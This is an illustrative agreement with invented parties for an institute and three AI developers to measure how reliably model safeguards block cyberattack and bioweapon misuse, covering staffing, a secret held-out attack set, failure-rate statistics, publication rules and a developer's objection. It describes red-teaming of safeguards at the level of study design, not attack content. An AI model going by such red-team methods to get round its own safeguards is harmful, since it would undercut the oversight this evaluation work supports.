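The parties and figures in the following example agreement are invented. An institute and three developers, A, B and C, want a way to measure how reliably safeguards stop people from using a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

| Matter | Term |
|---|---|
| Subjects | One model from each developer, plus a downloadable model with a published filter |
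| Institute staff | Two teams of three to run the tests, and two people to build a secret test set |
| Developers' staff | Two engineers each, who may explain their system but not grade answers |
| Access | Each model with and without safeguards, and the filters' records |
| Changes to models | Each developer keeps the tested version available until the study ends |
| Money | Public funds pay the institute's staff; developers give free computing, whose value the institute publishes |
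| Ownership | The institute owns the method and report; developers keep their models and data |
| Outsiders | A paid panel of five, which also picks a security-cleared reader to rule on deletions |
| Later roles | Nobody on the study writes the recommendation; its leaders wait six months before joining A, B or C |

Eight people working for nine months is six person-years. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, including overheads, the staff would cost $1.8 million, nearly a fifth of CAISI's annual budget.

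The study compares the share of harmful requests on a fixed list that get a useful answer with the number of hours a skilled attacker needs to break the safeguards. The share can mislead, although it looks simpler. If 1% of requests get through and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The two people outside the test teams write 300 new requests, ten for each of 30 methods of attack, to test whether either measure predicts how well the safeguards work against unfamiliar attacks. The developers and the other six researchers do not see these requests. The institute uses the set once on each version of a model, on computers whose records the developer cannot read. A developer that saw the requests could adjust its filters to block those particular ones.

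If a safeguard stopped all 300 requests and each were an independent test, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below 1%. But ten requests that use the same method will often succeed or fail together. If they always do, the 300 requests amount to only 30 independent tests, and the limit rises to about 10%. Adding new methods is therefore better than rephrasing old requests. Even then, the result applies only to attacks like those in the set.

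| Time | Work | What the institute publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | The parties sign | The contract, the payments and the evidence that would persuade the institute |
| Months 1–2 | The panel and developers comment on the plan | The test plan and scoring rules |
| Months 3–5 | Both teams test every model without comparing notes | Nothing |
| Month 6 | The institute runs the secret set | Nothing |
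| Month 7 | Developers get 30 days to comment on the draft | Nothing |
| Month 8 | The reader rules on deletions, and dissenters write their opinions | Nothing |
| Month 9 | An official outside the study makes the decision | The report, dissents, a log of contacts and results labelled A, B and C |
| Month 15 | The study closes | The developers' names beside their results, and the secret set without its dangerous parts |

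Any researcher, developer or panel member may add up to two pages of dissent. The institute's managers may remove details that would help an attacker but may not otherwise edit the dissent. These rules address the weakness of joint authorship in the aducanumab case.

The institute also publishes its rules for the final decision before testing begins. It will issue guidance on a measure if the two teams' results differ by no more than a factor of two and the measure ranks the four models in the same order as the secret set does. A worthless measure would get the order right by luck one time in 24, or one in six with only three models. The institute will propose a standard only if another institute repeats the result with a developer from outside the study. If neither measure passes, it will issue no guidance and publish the failure.

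Suppose one team breaks A's safeguards in three hours and the other needs fifteen. Attack time fails the test because it depends too much on the attacker. The fixed list passes, so the institute issues guidance on using it, with a warning that every model did worse on the secret set. The institute does not propose a standard because nobody has yet repeated the work elsewhere. The government department that agreed to receive the results has 90 days to reply publicly.

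### When one developer objects

On the secret set of 300 requests, A's safeguards let through 12 (4%), C's let through 18 (6%), and B's let through 54 (18%). In month seven, B asks the institute to leave out B's result. It argues that the figure would attract attackers and that it has improved its filters since the test.

The contract lets B request only corrections of fact and the removal of trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, so B cannot have a finding removed because it is embarrassing. The reader compares the full draft with B's proposed version and takes out the descriptions of two attack methods and the name of the filter that failed. The reader keeps the 18% figure because an attacker could learn almost nothing from it about how to get in. B's complaint about its improved filters is fair. In month six the institute had also run the secret set on each developer's newest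 version, and B's let through 27 requests, or 9%. The report includes both figures and a one-page reply from B.

B may still decide to leave. In its four-developer pilot, METR offered companies a "silent exit option", which probably made it easier to recruit them. Here, a silent exit would distort the result, because removing B would lower the average failure rate for the three developers from 9.3% to 5% for the remaining two. The contract therefore lets B stop providing access at any time, but not withdraw results that the institute has already collected. If B leaves, the report will also record that it did so after seeing the draft.

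B may refuse to join the next study as a result, and the institute has no power to make it. Other developers may refuse to sign such a contract at all, and the institute might then have to leave their names out permanently to get the study done. Letting B's result go unreported would be worse, because A and C would learn that they could keep their results out too.

The government could also object to publication. No contract with developers can stop a minister or the White House from ordering an institute to keep a report secret, but the contract can let the panel announce that the study is finished and that someone other than the developers has withheld it.
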